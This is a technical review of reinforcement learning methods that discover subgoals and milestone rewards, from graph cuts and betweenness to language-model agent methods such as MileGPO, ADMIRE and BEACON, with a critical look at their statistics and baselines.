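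This needs many paths. Menache, Mannor and Shimkin (2002), in *Q-Cut*, looked at the connections between states instead. Their algorithm turns the agent's history into a graph, with a node for each visited state and an arc for each observed move. The capacity of the arc from i to j is the number of moves from i to j divided by the number of visits to i. The algorithm picks a source, such as a random square in the left room, and a sink, such as the goal. It then finds the minimum cut, which is the set of arcs with the smallest total capacity whose removal separates source from sink. To avoid trivial cuts, it accepts only those with a high quality score:

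$$Q = \frac{|N_s| \, |N_t|}{A(N_s, N_t)}$$

The numerator is the product of the numbers of states on the two sides of the cut, and A is the number of arcs between the sides. On the 99-square grid, counting arcs in one direction, a cut at the doorway scores 49 × 50 / 1 = 2,450, while cutting off a corner square scores 1 × 98 / 2 = 49. The state on the far side of the accepted cut, here the doorway, becomes the subgoal. The agent then learns an option for reaching it by replaying its recorded moves with an artificial reward at the doorway.

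The agent improved noticeably within two to three episodes, averaged over 50 runs. Menache and colleagues report that McGovern and Barto's method took about 25 episodes on the same maze. The agent only has to cross a doorway once for it to appear on the graph, whereas comparing successes with failures requires several examples of each. But the sink in this experiment was the goal, so the speed partly reflects knowing where the agent needed to go.

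A cut through the whole graph works less well in a building with many rooms, and its cost grows with the cube of the number of states. Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto (2005), in *Identifying Useful Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning by Local Graph Partitioning*, therefore built small graphs from only the most recent 500 moves. Their method, L-Cut, looks for a division into blocks A and B with a low value of

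$$\text{NCut}(A,B) = \frac{\text{cut}(A,B)}{\text{vol}(A)} + \frac{\text{cut}(B,A)}{\text{vol}(B)}$$

where cut(A,B) counts the moves from A to B and vol(A) counts all moves that start in A. The first fraction estimates the chance that an agent in block A crosses to B on its next move. If the agent makes 250 moves from each room and crosses the doorway once each way, NCut is 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008, well below the method's threshold of 0.05.

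A graph of one short stretch of movement can suggest a doorway where none exists, so L-Cut accepts a state as a subgoal only after it has appeared in at least ten such graphs and bordered a good cut in more than a quarter of them. In 50 trials on a two-room grid, L-Cut found exactly one subgoal each time. It was the doorway in 34 trials and a square next to the doorway in the other 16.

Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, argued that a doorway is useful because it lies between so many pairs of places, and that dividing the graph into blocks captures this only indirectly. They measured it with betweenness:

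$$B(v) = \sum_{s \neq t \neq v} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}} \, w_{st}$$

For each start s and destination t, σ_st is the number of shortest paths between them, σ_st(v) is the number that pass through state v, and w_st is a weight for how much that journey matters. A subgoal is a local maximum, a state that scores higher than its neighbours.

In the two-room grid, the peaks are the squares on either side of the doorway, which score slightly higher than the doorway itself. The grid has 99 squares, with 49 in each room plus the doorway. With equal weights and counting journeys from left to right, the doorway lies between 49 × 49 = 2,401 pairs of squares. The square to its left lies between the other 48 squares of its room and the 50 squares beyond it, which makes 2,400 pairs. That square still scores higher because it also lies on some shortest paths within its own room, for example from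 the squares directly above it to those directly below. The difference hardly matters for an agent that has to change rooms.

The agent learned much faster with these subgoals than with single moves alone. Randomly chosen subgoals also helped in some tests, though much less. The main drawback is that exact betweenness requires the complete graph, which an agent that is still exploring doesn't have. Şimşek and Barto partly addressed this by finding peaks on many small graphs and keeping the states that were peaks often enough.

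### What later methods changed

All these methods assume that the agent can tell when it has returned to a state. That is easy with 99 squares but hard with camera images, which almost never repeat exactly. Later methods mostly changed what counts as a node. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews methods that search for routes directly among the experiences in the agent's memory, and others that build graphs of landmarks in a latent space, where a network has learned to place related states close together. Its own system, Skipper, generates possible checkpoints with a model and prunes them. Other methods changed the criterion for choosing subgoals. *Goal Discovery with Causal Capacity for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects states where the agent's choices most influence what follows, and has the agent explore onwards from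 the latest subgoal it has learned to reach.

The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) describes all these methods as a loop in which the agent gathers experience, uses it to specify subgoals, learns to reach them and starts again. Every pass could revise the subgoals, but some methods specify them only once, and others keep adding new ones without revising the old ones.

Researchers returned to the plain graph for language-model agents, because text observations often repeat exactly. In *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) merge all the rollouts of a task into one graph and compute the shortest distance from each state to success. Their method, GraphGPO, gives an action more credit the closer it brings the agent to success, and compares it with the other actions taken from the same state. A good first action can therefore earn credit even in a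 failed rollout, if another rollout succeeded from the state it led to. This is useful because, early in training on ALFWorld, about 22% of the steps in failed rollouts made progress, while about 65% of the steps in successful ones didn't.

GraphGPO names no subgoals, and distance to the end is a blunt measure. Two states can both be three steps from success although agents usually fail from one of them. Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MileGPO*, found that GraphGPO gave equal credit to 54.4% of the pairs of actions taken from the same state in ALFWorld, and to 72.7% in WebShop. Their method adds milestones to break these ties. (A later method, *GraphHCA* (2026), also takes step-level credit from the pooled graph, but does so by comparing an action's probability before and after the outcome is known.)

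### How MileGPO finds milestones

MileGPO collects eight rollouts of a task and merges them into a graph. Every state that a successful rollout visited is a candidate milestone, apart from the final one. Each candidate gets a score from three quantities:

- Lift is the success rate of the rollouts that visited the state minus the success rate of the whole group, or zero if the difference is negative.
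- Coverage is the share of successful rollouts that visited the state.
- Connectivity is the number of arcs into and out of the state, divided by the largest such number among the candidates.

The score is lift plus coverage plus a quarter of connectivity. Suppose four of eight rollouts succeed in deleting the note, a group success rate of 0.5. Four of the five rollouts that reach the list of notes succeed, a rate of 0.8, so the list's lift is 0.3. The home screen appears in all eight rollouts, so its coverage is complete, but its success rate equals the group's and its lift is 0. Two rollouts use the search bar, and both succeed. The connectivity values below are made up.

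| State | Rollouts that visit it | Successful ones | Lift | Coverage | Connectivity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home screen | 8 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| List of notes | 5 | 4 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.40 |
| Search results | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.05 |

Ranking by coverage correctly puts the list of notes first. But it also puts the home screen above the search results, even though every failed rollout visited the home screen and no rollout that reached the search results failed. A state that every successful rollout visits gets high coverage even if every failed rollout visits it too.

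MileGPO also identifies traps, which are states that only failed rollouts visited, either several of them or one repeatedly. If three of the four failures get stuck in the note editor and each returns to it twice, the editor's failure rate exceeds the group's by 0.5. The recurrence term adds a quarter of 0.75 × 2, or 0.375, for a trap score of 0.875.

The next step turns scores into rewards. MileGPO divides the scores by the largest one in the task to get what Qian and colleagues call reliability weights. Each state then gets a potential, a number that says how promising it is:

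$$\Phi^+(s) = \max_{v} \; \bar{S}(v) \, \omega^{d(s,v)}$$

where $\bar{S}(v)$ is the weight of milestone v, d(s, v) is the number of steps from s to v, and ω is 0.2. An action earns extra credit if it raises the potential, and it loses credit (at a quarter of the rate) if it moves towards a trap. Falls in the milestone potential cost nothing, which means that the rule lacks the guarantee of classical potential-based shaping that the best policy stays the same.

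Suppose the agent taps from the home screen straight to the list of notes. If all milestones have equal weight, both states have a potential of 1, and the correct tap earns no extra credit. With reliability weights, the home screen's potential is 1.25 / 1.40 = 0.89 and the list's is 1, so the tap earns 0.11. If the home screen weren't a milestone, its potential would be 0.2 because it is one step from the list, so the tap would earn 0.8.

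The last step tries to remove such milestones. MileGPO scores every action that leads into a candidate. It adds how much closer the action brings the agent to success to how far the candidate's success rate is above or below average, then subtracts any excess failures compared with other actions from the same state. In the example, tapping through to the list of notes cuts the distance by 1 and the list's success rate is 0.3 above average, so the progress score is 1.3. No successful rollout returns to the home screen, so no action into it counts as progress. In the ALFWorld version, the home screen's weight then drops to zero.

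MileGPO also compares branches, the different actions that rollouts took from the same state. If five rollouts open the notes app from the home screen and four succeed, while three open the calendar and all fail, the branch to the notes app has a margin of 0.8. This margin further raises the weight of the list of notes.

The weights have less statistical support than the word "reliability" suggests. If five of eight rollouts visit a state that has no effect on success, the chance that all four successes are among those five is 5 in 70, or about 7%. A graph with dozens of states can easily contain a few such coincidences. A state visited by only one rollout, which succeeded, gets a lift of 0.5, more than the list of notes. Estimates based on the Beta distribution would reverse that order, giving 0.67 for the state with one success in one visit and 0.71 for the list of notes, with four in five.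 However, MileGPO rebuilds the graph from new rollouts at every iteration, so none of its milestones can describe an older policy.

### Correlation and progress

Qian and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested it on 134 ALFWorld tasks outside the training distribution. They also trained versions with steps of the method removed:

| Version | ALFWorld, out of distribution | WebShop |
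|---|---|---|
| GraphGPO, no milestones | 91.5% | 74.8% |
| Milestones with equal weights | 89.7% | 73.8% |
| Milestones with reliability weights | 90.9% | 77.2% |
| Full MileGPO | 94.6% | 78.6% |

The agent did worse with unweighted milestones than with none. On ALFWorld, even weighted milestones didn't beat the baseline until the progress checks and branch comparison were added. This is probably because a state on a successful path may not have contributed to the success. About 65% of steps in successful rollouts make no progress, so many candidate milestones are detours that the agent recovered from, and equal weights reward these detours as much as necessary stages.

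However, the gap between 89.7% and 91.5% is only two to three tasks out of 134, and full MileGPO leads the baseline by about four. Each version was trained once, so the variation across the three test runs reflects only the randomness of testing. MileGPO's lead on WebShop also depends on which GraphGPO result it is compared with. Qian and colleagues got 74.8% when they ran GraphGPO, but Cheng and colleagues had reported 78.65%, which is as good as MileGPO's score.

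A replay of stored WebShop rollouts tests the mechanism more directly. Qian and colleagues took 569 pairs of actions to which GraphGPO had given equal credit. Both actions in a pair were taken from the same state, one in a successful rollout and the other in a failed one. Milestones with equal weights ranked the successful action higher in 17.0% of the pairs, and milestones weighted by reliability did so in 26.5%. But an action counts as successful here if its rollout succeeded, and those same outcomes determine the reliability weights, so a method that merely copied the outcomes would do very well on this test.

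The paper's main example of such a correction rewards a step that didn't decide the outcome. The task is to buy a green shirt in extra small, with a youth fit, for under $40. One rollout searches with the right price limit and the other searches for shirts between $40 and $50. Both searches list the same $16.99 shirt, and both rollouts open it and choose green and extra small. The second then buys it without selecting the youth fit and fails. The first selects the youth fit, makes many useless clicks, and succeeds. The reliability weights give the first rollout's search a large advantage over the other, which the paper presents as a reward for respecting the price limit. Respecting the limit is a good habit, but the second rollout failed because of the fit. The branch comparison couldn't have corrected this either, since it also relies on outcomes, and Qian and colleagues note that it doesn't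 estimate a causal effect.

A method would have to return to the same state and try the other action several times to tell cause from coincidence. MileGPO avoids these extra trials by reusing rollouts the agent has already made.

### Subtasks from demonstrations

A demonstration provides an example of success from the start of training. *GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) used 25 demonstration videos for each of several simulated robot tasks, such as opening a box and putting two shoes into it. The videos don't include the robot's commands or labels for the stages.

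GORDON turns each video frame into a graph of objects and the distances between them. It leaves out the robot's arm, whose movement would otherwise dominate, and gives extra weight to objects that have moved. A neural network learns to place frames from the same stage of different videos close together. The reward for a frame is the negative distance to the average final frame, so it rises towards zero as the task nears completion.

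In long tasks, this reward stays fairly level while the arm moves into position, then jumps when the box opens or a shoe goes in. GORDON cuts the videos at these jumps, so the number of jumps determines the number of subtasks. Each segment gets its own reward and its own policy, and at test time the policies run one after the other. In the three tasks for which Protopapa and colleagues show reward curves, the cuts lie close to the true ends of the subtasks.

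On four long tasks, GORDON succeeded in 74.4% of attempts on average. Agents trained with one hand-made reward for the whole task never succeeded, and those trained with separate hand-made rewards for hand-chosen subtasks succeeded in 49.0% of attempts. The gain over not dividing the task is convincing, but it is less clear that the discovered subtasks are better than the hand-chosen ones, since the two versions also use different rewards. The hand-made reward for placing each shoe averaged 80% over five runs with a standard deviation of 44.7 points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give.

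The shape of the reward was also more useful for finding the stages than for training the agent to complete them. With the learned distance alone, the policies opened the box in 86.4% of attempts but placed the first shoe in only 2.5% and the second in none. When a classifier added a bonus for completing each subtask, much like a milestone reward, the rates rose to 98.8%, 98.8% and 95.0%.

Protopapa and colleagues took the identities and positions of objects from the simulator, but a real robot would need a detector. A separate motion planner also moves the arm into position between subtasks. The division into subtasks reflects how the demonstrator did the task and is fixed before the policies start learning, so an agent that found a different order would not get a new list of subtasks.

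### Subgoals that earn no reward

A subgoal is hardest to discover when it is necessary but the reward gives no indication of it. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) studied this in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, using a grid where four agents have to get past three coloured lasers to reach an exit. An agent can safely block a laser of its own colour to let the others through, but a laser of another colour kills it. Agents earn 1 for collecting a gem or reaching the exit and lose 1 for dying. They earn nothing for getting past a laser, even though the team can't finish without doing so.

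Their definition of a bottleneck resembles Q-Cut's. A bottleneck is a smallest set of transitions whose removal would cut off all starting states from all goals. It has zero-incentive dynamics if none of its transitions earns more than the ordinary reward, which is usually zero.

Molinghen and Lenaerts trained two algorithms designed to exploit subgoals, MASER and HAVEN, and three without subgoals, including VDN. Each algorithm trained for 4 million steps with 16 random seeds, and neither subgoal algorithm did better than VDN. When they added a shaping reward for crossing the environment's lasers, all five learned to bring every agent to the exit.

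Their explanation is that the subgoal methods implicitly need subgoals to be rewarded. This fits MASER, which selects states by their expected return and so has little basis for choosing where returns are uninformative. But VDN also succeeded once the crossing was rewarded. The second experiment therefore shows that rewarding the crossing solves the task, but it doesn't show whether MASER or HAVEN identified the crossings even then. It would be premature to reject the whole approach based on one map and two subgoal methods.

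A further experiment, run with 30 seeds on a smaller map with two lasers, delayed the extra reward by up to four steps after each crossing. The number of rewards stayed the same, but the agents learned better the sooner the reward came, which is another reason to reward milestones as they happen.

Molinghen and Lenaerts also report that a denser reward can lower the success rate, but they increased the density by disabling unrewarded moves rather than by adding milestones, so the result is limited evidence against milestones. Their small map had 101 possible moves, three of which led to the goal and earned a reward, giving a density of 3/101, or 2.97%. Disabling up to four unrewarded moves raised the density to as much as 3/97, or 3.09%, and made the goal harder to reach. An agent that moved at random for 200,000 steps, in episodes of 12 to 14 steps, reached the goal less often on the denser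 maps.

The result shows that the share of rewarded moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because it also depends on how many useless moves a map allows. The experiment involved no added rewards and no learning, so it did not test whether adding rewards helps. In the laser experiments, adding rewards clearly did help.

### Before the first success

Methods that compare successes with failures can't start without a success. Şimşek and Barto raised this objection to diverse density early on, pointing out that it requires at least one success and typically many more. The objection also applies to MileGPO. If all eight rollouts fail, no state is a candidate milestone and every distance to success is infinite. The graph can then add only a penalty for moving towards states that the rollouts keep revisiting.

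MileGPO can start learning because its language model occasionally succeeds without training. Qian and colleagues report a 4.1% success rate on ALFWorld with prompting alone. If every task had that success rate, about 28% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success, which is four or five of the 16 groups in each iteration. Success rates vary between tasks, so the true share is lower, but a few groups are enough to start learning. On tasks the model never completes, MileGPO has no advantage over outcome reward. Zheng and colleagues' phone agent has the same limitation.

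Demonstrations avoid the problem, but someone has to collect them. Graph methods such as L-Cut and betweenness also avoid it, because they use the connections between states and don't need outcomes. An agent using them can recognise a doorway before it has ever found the goal. However, it will also find doorways that lead nowhere useful, and it has to visit the same states repeatedly.

That last requirement is hard to meet in larger problems. Molinghen and Lenaerts adapted L-Cut to teams of agents and let them move at random for a million steps on a simple map with one bottleneck. The method found the bottleneck clearly with one agent, but the signal was weaker with two and disappeared with three, while the computing time grew exponentially. On the 99-square grid, three agents that can't share a square have about 941,000 joint positions, so a million steps would visit each about once on average.

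## How does a milestone list that is rewritten during training work?

Phone screens may vary too much between rollouts for graph methods to work, but a language model can read a successful rollout and list the steps that mattered. Zheng and colleagues based ADMIRE (Adaptive Milestone Reward) on this idea. GPT-4o writes a list of milestones for each task and can rewrite it when the agent succeeds again.

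### One training iteration

In each iteration, the agent performs eight rollouts of each of four tasks, using 32 emulated phones at once. If any rollout of a task succeeds, ADMIRE sends a successful one to GPT-4o as a series of action descriptions and screenshots.

After the first success at a task, GPT-4o writes the list from scratch. Its instructions are to include only necessary steps, keep them short and distinct, and replace details that change from run to run, such as names and dates, with placeholders.

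After later successes, GPT-4o receives the existing list along with the new rollout. It should change the list only if the new rollout clearly shows a simpler, more precise or more effective set of steps. ADMIRE adopts the new list without first testing whether the agent learns better from it.

The list is updated before scoring, so the new list applies to the same eight rollouts that led to it. The rollout that GPT-4o read will match most of the list, but a rollout that succeeded by a different route may match very little of it.

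ADMIRE scores a rollout by going through it step by step, with a pointer to the next milestone. A sentence-embedding model converts that milestone and the description of the agent's action into vectors, and the cosine similarity of the vectors measures how close the two texts are in meaning. A similarity above 0.75 counts as a hit and advances the pointer. This matching leaves some room for exploitation, but it is fast. It made 500 comparisons in 11 seconds, while GPT-4o needed about 780 seconds.

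### What each step earns

ADMIRE treats successful and failed rollouts differently. Let $s_t$ be the similarity at step t, K the number of milestones on the list and k the number reached. The milestone reward is

$$R_{\text{mil}}(t) = \begin{cases} s_t & \text{at a hit} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \quad \text{(success)} \qquad R_{\text{mil}}(t) = \begin{cases} k/K + 0.5\,s_t & \text{at a hit} \\ k/K & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \quad \text{(failure)}$$

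Successful rollouts often contain wasted taps, so only the steps that hit a milestone earn extra. In a failed rollout, every step earns something for the progress made. The total reward for a step in epoch E is

$$R(t) = R_{\text{outcome}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.3 \times 0.99^{E} \times R_{\text{mil}}(t)$$

Here $R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for every step of a successful rollout and 0 for every step of a failed one, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is −1 if the agent's output isn't a valid action. The milestone weight starts at 0.3 and shrinks by 1% per epoch, to about 0.11 after 100 epochs.

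Suppose a rollout reaches two of four milestones and fails. At the starting weight, an ordinary step gets a reward of 0.3 × 2/4 = 0.15, and a step that hits a milestone with similarity 0.8 gets 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.27. In a successful rollout, the same steps get 1 and 1.24. At this weight, no step of a failed rollout can get more than 0.45, so every step of a successful rollout gets a higher reward than any step of a failed one.

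The paper's text defines k as the number of milestones reached in the whole rollout, but its pseudocode defines k as the number reached so far. To see the difference, suppose the failed rollout has ten steps and reaches milestones at steps 2 and 5, while seven other ten-step rollouts reach none. ADMIRE calculates advantages by comparing each step's reward with the rewards of all 80 steps in the group.

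| Step | Reward, k for the whole rollout | Advantage | Reward, k so far | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | +2.1 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 2 (hit) | 0.27 | +4.1 | 0.195 | +3.5 |
| 3–4 | 0.15 | +2.1 | 0.075 | +1.1 |
| 5 (hit) | 0.27 | +4.1 | 0.27 | +4.9 |
| 6–10 | 0.15 | +2.1 | 0.15 | +2.6 |

The pseudocode's version gives steps 6 to 10, where the rollout went wrong, more than twice the advantage of steps 3 and 4, which led to the second milestone. The text's version at least treats both groups of steps equally. Neither version identifies the step that caused the failure.

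Comparing steps rather than whole rollouts also means that a saturated milestone still affects training. Suppose all eight rollouts succeed in ten steps and hit all four milestones with the same similarity. With outcome reward alone, the agent would learn nothing from them. In ADMIRE, the four steps in each rollout that hit a milestone have an advantage of about +1.2, and the other six have about −0.8. This discourages wasted taps, but also any necessary step that GPT-4o left off the list.

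### Results on phones and elsewhere

Zheng and colleagues trained two sizes of the same model with each type of reward. The table shows success rates on AndroidWorld, where the agents trained, and on MobileMiniWoB++, where they didn't.

| Reward | AndroidWorld, 3B | MobileMiniWoB++, 3B | AndroidWorld, 7B | MobileMiniWoB++, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 18.1% | 52.1% | 32.8% | 57.6% |
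| Outcome | 26.7% | 55.6% | 39.7% | 51.1% |
| Process | 27.5% | 54.3% | 36.2% | 58.8% |
| Fixed milestones, written by people | 28.4% | 55.6% | 41.4% | 63.0% |
| Fixed milestones, from the 7B agent's training | 27.6% | 54.4% | – | – |
| Revised milestones (ADMIRE) | 31.0% | 57.6% | 44.0% | 61.1% |

A 7-billion-parameter agent trained with ADMIRE scored 44.0% on AndroidWorld. This isn't a high score by 2026 standards, as *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) measured 69.3% for GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, a larger phone agent. The relevant comparison is between rewards, and the differences are small in absolute terms. The agent completed 51 tasks with ADMIRE, 46 with outcome reward and 42 with process reward.

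The AndroidWorld scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks, which suggests that each agent attempted each task once. ADMIRE solved five more tasks than outcome reward. Even if it also solved every task that outcome reward solved, which is the best case for ADMIRE, chance would produce a split as one-sided as 5–0 about 6% of the time. The paper marks ADMIRE's results as statistically significant, but a single attempt per task can't establish that its advantage over outcome reward is significant.

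The gain on hard tasks looks larger, at 19.0% against 9.5%, but that is probably four solved tasks against two. The breakdown by difficulty also implies that the agent trained with outcome reward solved 42 tasks in total, while the main result gives 46.

The evidence from other environments is more consistent. Zheng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld and WebShop using GRPO, *DAPO*'s algorithm and RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others. ADMIRE beat both outcome reward and process reward in all six combinations of environment and algorithm. Its lead over outcome reward was 2.3 to 8.6 points on ALFWorld and 6.2 to 7.0 on WebShop.

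A training epoch with ADMIRE took 188 seconds on average, 12.7% longer than with outcome reward and about half as long as with process reward.

### Which parts of the reward matter

Removing the progress reward k/K from failed rollouts lowered performance the most, apparently because the bonus for hits alone was too sparse for the agent to learn much from its failures. Adding the progress reward to successful rollouts also lowered performance. Every step in those rollouts already earns 1, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that a further reward for every step dilutes the credit for the important ones.

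The milestone weight has an inverted-U effect. With a weight of 0, the 7B agent scored 39.7% on AndroidWorld. It peaked at 44.0% with a weight of 0.3, stayed high up to 0.75 and declined at 0.9. On MobileMiniWoB++, the peak was 63.3%, at 0.45. (The main experiments use 0.3, the best value on the benchmark that they report, so the 44.0% may be slightly flattering.)

Zheng and colleagues attribute the decline at high weights to milestones overshadowing the task. For example, suppose a failed rollout reaches its third milestone out of four with a similarity of 0.8. At a weight of 0.9, the formula gives that step a reward of 0.9 × (0.75 + 0.4) = 1.035, slightly more than an ordinary step in a successful rollout earns.

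Removing the weight's decay did no harm, and the score on MobileMiniWoB++ rose from 61.1% to 62.0%. The paper takes this as a sign that revised milestones stay useful late in training. A simpler explanation is that the weight cancels out of the advantages when all the rollouts in a group fail, or all succeed (as long as the agent's actions are valid), so the decay matters only in groups with both successes and failures.

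### Fixed against revised milestones

ADMIRE's distinctive claim is that revising the milestone list helps. On AndroidWorld, revised milestones beat the fixed human ones by 2.6 points at both model sizes, or three tasks out of 116. Even if the agents differed on only those three tasks, chance would produce a split that one-sided one time in four. On MobileMiniWoB++, revised milestones led by 2.0 points with the 3B model, but fixed ones led by 1.9 with the 7B model (63.0% against 61.1%). Averaged over the two benchmarks, the 7B agents differ by only 0.4 points.

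The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of revision, because people wrote the fixed lists and GPT-4o wrote the revised ones. The annotators followed the same instructions, but they may have chosen different steps or phrased them in ways that the embedding model matched less reliably. A cleaner test would compare GPT-4o's first list for each task, kept fixed, with a list that it keeps revising. It would also help to know how much the lists changed. GPT-4o keeps a list by default, so many lists may have stayed close to their first version, in which case the gain would come mostly from who wrote them.

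In the closest experiment to this test, Zheng and colleagues took the lists that GPT-4o had revised throughout the 7B agent's training, froze the final versions, and used them to train the 3B agent. It scored 27.6% on AndroidWorld, compared with 31.0% when the lists were revised using its own successes, a difference of four tasks. This fits the idea that a list should match the agent that learns from it, since the larger model may have found routes that the smaller one couldn't follow. But it doesn't show that revision during training is necessary, because a frozen list based on the 3B agent's first successes might have worked just as well.

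Human raters gave the final lists an average score of 4.42 out of 5 and found serious errors, such as invented screen elements, in fewer than 5% of them. The ratings show that GPT-4o can summarise a rollout, and the 3B agent's gains also suggest this. But the raters didn't compare the final lists with the first ones.

*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) reports a test of this kind for another part of an agent. It trains a coding agent while a second model rewrites the agent's tools and its hooks (small programs that run automatically around the agent's actions). Continuing to rewrite them as the agent changed worked better than freezing early versions. This supports revising milestones only indirectly, because tools also help the agent act, while milestones affect only the training signal. Unlike ADMIRE, the method keeps a revision only if it raises the agent's pass rate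 or the share of tasks it can learn from, without lowering the other. This rule would be easy to apply to milestones.

### One list, several routes

Even a revised list describes only one route at a time. In *StainFlow* (2026), Hao, Hao and colleagues object that phone tasks often allow several routes, such as a search, a share menu or a history page. If half the agent's successes use the search bar and half scroll down the on-screen list, then whichever method the milestone names, half of the successes get no credit for that step or any later one.

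StainFlow instead tracks the things a task mentions, such as the note to delete. A vision-language model looks for them in each screenshot, and each has a score that is high while it is visible and fades after it disappears. High scores and sudden changes in score mark candidate steps, and the model then checks whether these steps made real progress. Hao and colleagues report a relative improvement of 3.2% in success after training, which is at most about three percentage points.

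*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also derives the subgoals from each finished rollout. A model divides the rollout into groups of consecutive actions that seem to have the same purpose. It then scores whether each action served its group's purpose and whether the group served the task. An action needs a good score on both to earn a high reward, so opening the calendar flawlessly earns little if the task is to delete a note.

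These methods keep no list from one rollout to the next, so nothing can become outdated. However, they bring back the main weakness of process rewards, because a model has to judge the agent's steps. On a benchmark of important good and bad actions by desktop agents, the method by Shang and colleagues was right 81.2% of the time, compared with 62.1% for their own implementation of StainFlow with the same 27-billion-parameter model.

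### Milestones that are changes of state

BEACON, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, uses changes that the environment reports as milestones. It uses no judge, and its detection rules stay fixed throughout training. In ALFWorld, a program detects responses such as the message confirming that the agent has picked up an egg. In WebShop, it detects moves to a page closer to the right product. ScienceWorld, a text environment with simulated science experiments, reports completed subgoals directly.

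BEACON cuts each rollout at its milestones. If a segment ends with milestone k at step $t_k$, each step in it earns

$$r_t = R_{\text{ms}} \, \gamma^{\,t_k - t}, \qquad \gamma = 0.95$$

where $R_{\text{ms}}$ is the size of the milestone reward. Steps closer to the milestone earn more, and steps in an unfinished last segment earn nothing. The segment-level advantage is the step's reward minus the average reward per step in the same segment of all rollouts that reached milestone k. BEACON adds this to the usual GRPO advantage, which compares the final outcomes:

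$$A_t = A^{\text{outcome}} + A_t^{\text{segment}}$$

Suppose two rollouts pick up the egg, one after four steps and the other after ten, and the milestone reward is 1. The average reward per step is 0.93 in the short segment and 0.80 in the long one, which gives a baseline of 0.865. The step that picks up the egg has a segment advantage of +0.135 in both rollouts. The first step has an advantage of about −0.01 in the short segment and −0.235 in the long one. The agent therefore learns to reach the egg quickly, even if both rollouts later fail to heat it.

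ADMIRE rewards partial progress differently. If only one rollout reaches the egg, BEACON compares that rollout's steps only with each other, so their segment advantages add up to zero. The later steps gain what the earlier ones lose, even if the earlier ones were also necessary. In ADMIRE, with k counted over the whole rollout, all of that rollout's steps would gain relative to rollouts that made no progress.

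If γ = 1 in this formula, every step in a completed segment earns the same reward. Each reward then equals the baseline, so the segment advantage is always zero and BEACON becomes GRPO. In the ablations, this version scored 71.8% on ALFWorld, close to the 72.8% listed for GRPO, but on WebShop it scored 64.1%, compared with 56.8% listed for GRPO. Since the two algorithms should be identical, the 7.3-point difference on WebShop suggests that chance or differences in setup could account for a similar amount of BEACON's other gains.

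### How large is BEACON's lead?

One likely reason for this gap is where the baselines came from. The GRPO scores in the BEACON paper match those in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) for every ALFWorld task type. That paper introduced GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state in different rollouts, and its GiGPO scores on ALFWorld also match those in BEACON's table. Wang and colleagues describe identical training settings for all methods. But Feng and colleagues averaged three runs and allowed 50 steps per ALFWorld task, while BEACON's results come from one run with a limit of 30 steps and 128 test attempts.

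Other teams have retrained the same baselines on ALFWorld with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Method | BEACON's paper | *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented* | Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 75.8% | – |
| GiGPO | 86.1% | 85.5% | 90.2% |
| BEACON | 91.4% | – | – |

The middle column comes from *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Qian and colleagues trained for 300 iterations, twice as long as Wang and colleagues, because the validation scores were still changing at the published settings. Their GiGPO agent reached 76.2% on WebShop, slightly above BEACON's 75.6%, but it was allowed 30 steps per purchase and BEACON's agent only 15. BEACON's lead over GRPO on ALFWorld is too large for these differences to explain, but its lead over GiGPO might disappear with longer training.

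BEACON's 92.9% on long ALFWorld tasks is identical to its score on a single task type, in which the agent has to find two objects and put them in place. Each baseline's scores on the two also match. BEACON's percentage is consistent with 13 successes out of 14, or 26 out of 28, so it is weak evidence about long tasks in general.

On ScienceWorld, BEACON succeeded in 45.3% of tasks with the smaller model, compared with 21.1% for GRPO and 25.8% for GiGPO. With the 7B model, BEACON succeeded in 64.3%, GRPO in 49.1% and GiGPO in 53.4%. ScienceWorld tasks often take more than 30 steps, so these results are better evidence that milestones help with long tasks.

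The most informative comparisons change only the milestones, like the earlier one with random checkpoints. Using only half of the real milestones, BEACON still reached 82.8% on ALFWorld, well above its score with random ones. A fixed list can therefore be useful even if it is incomplete, as long as its milestones correspond to real progress.

### When fixed milestones are enough

ADMIRE has to revise its milestones partly because they describe actions. A milestone such as "scroll down the list" becomes outdated when the agent starts to search instead. A milestone that describes a state, such as "the note is on the screen", remains valid however the agent gets there. Some of ADMIRE's milestones are worded almost this way, but the system still compares them with a description of the agent's action, so it can miss a new way of reaching the same state.

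A state milestone can become outdated only if the agent finds a way to finish the task without passing through that state. In ALFWorld this is rare, since the agent can't heat an egg and put it on the counter without picking it up first. Phones allow more ways to finish a task. For example, an agent might delete a note by removing its file in a file manager. The agent would pass the final check because the file is gone, but it would earn none of the milestones for opening the notes app, finding the note and selecting it.

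Fixed state milestones also need someone to write detection rules, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation because the rules require knowledge of each environment. A few text patterns are enough for ALFWorld, but AndroidWorld would need many more rules, since a rule for finding a note won't detect a calendar entry. ADMIRE uses a language model instead, but its milestones are vaguer and may need revision. No experiment compares the two approaches fairly. On ALFWorld with GRPO, ADMIRE gained 2.3 points over outcome reward and BEACON gained 18.6, but the two methods also calculate advantages differently, and BEACON's baseline probably comes from another paper.

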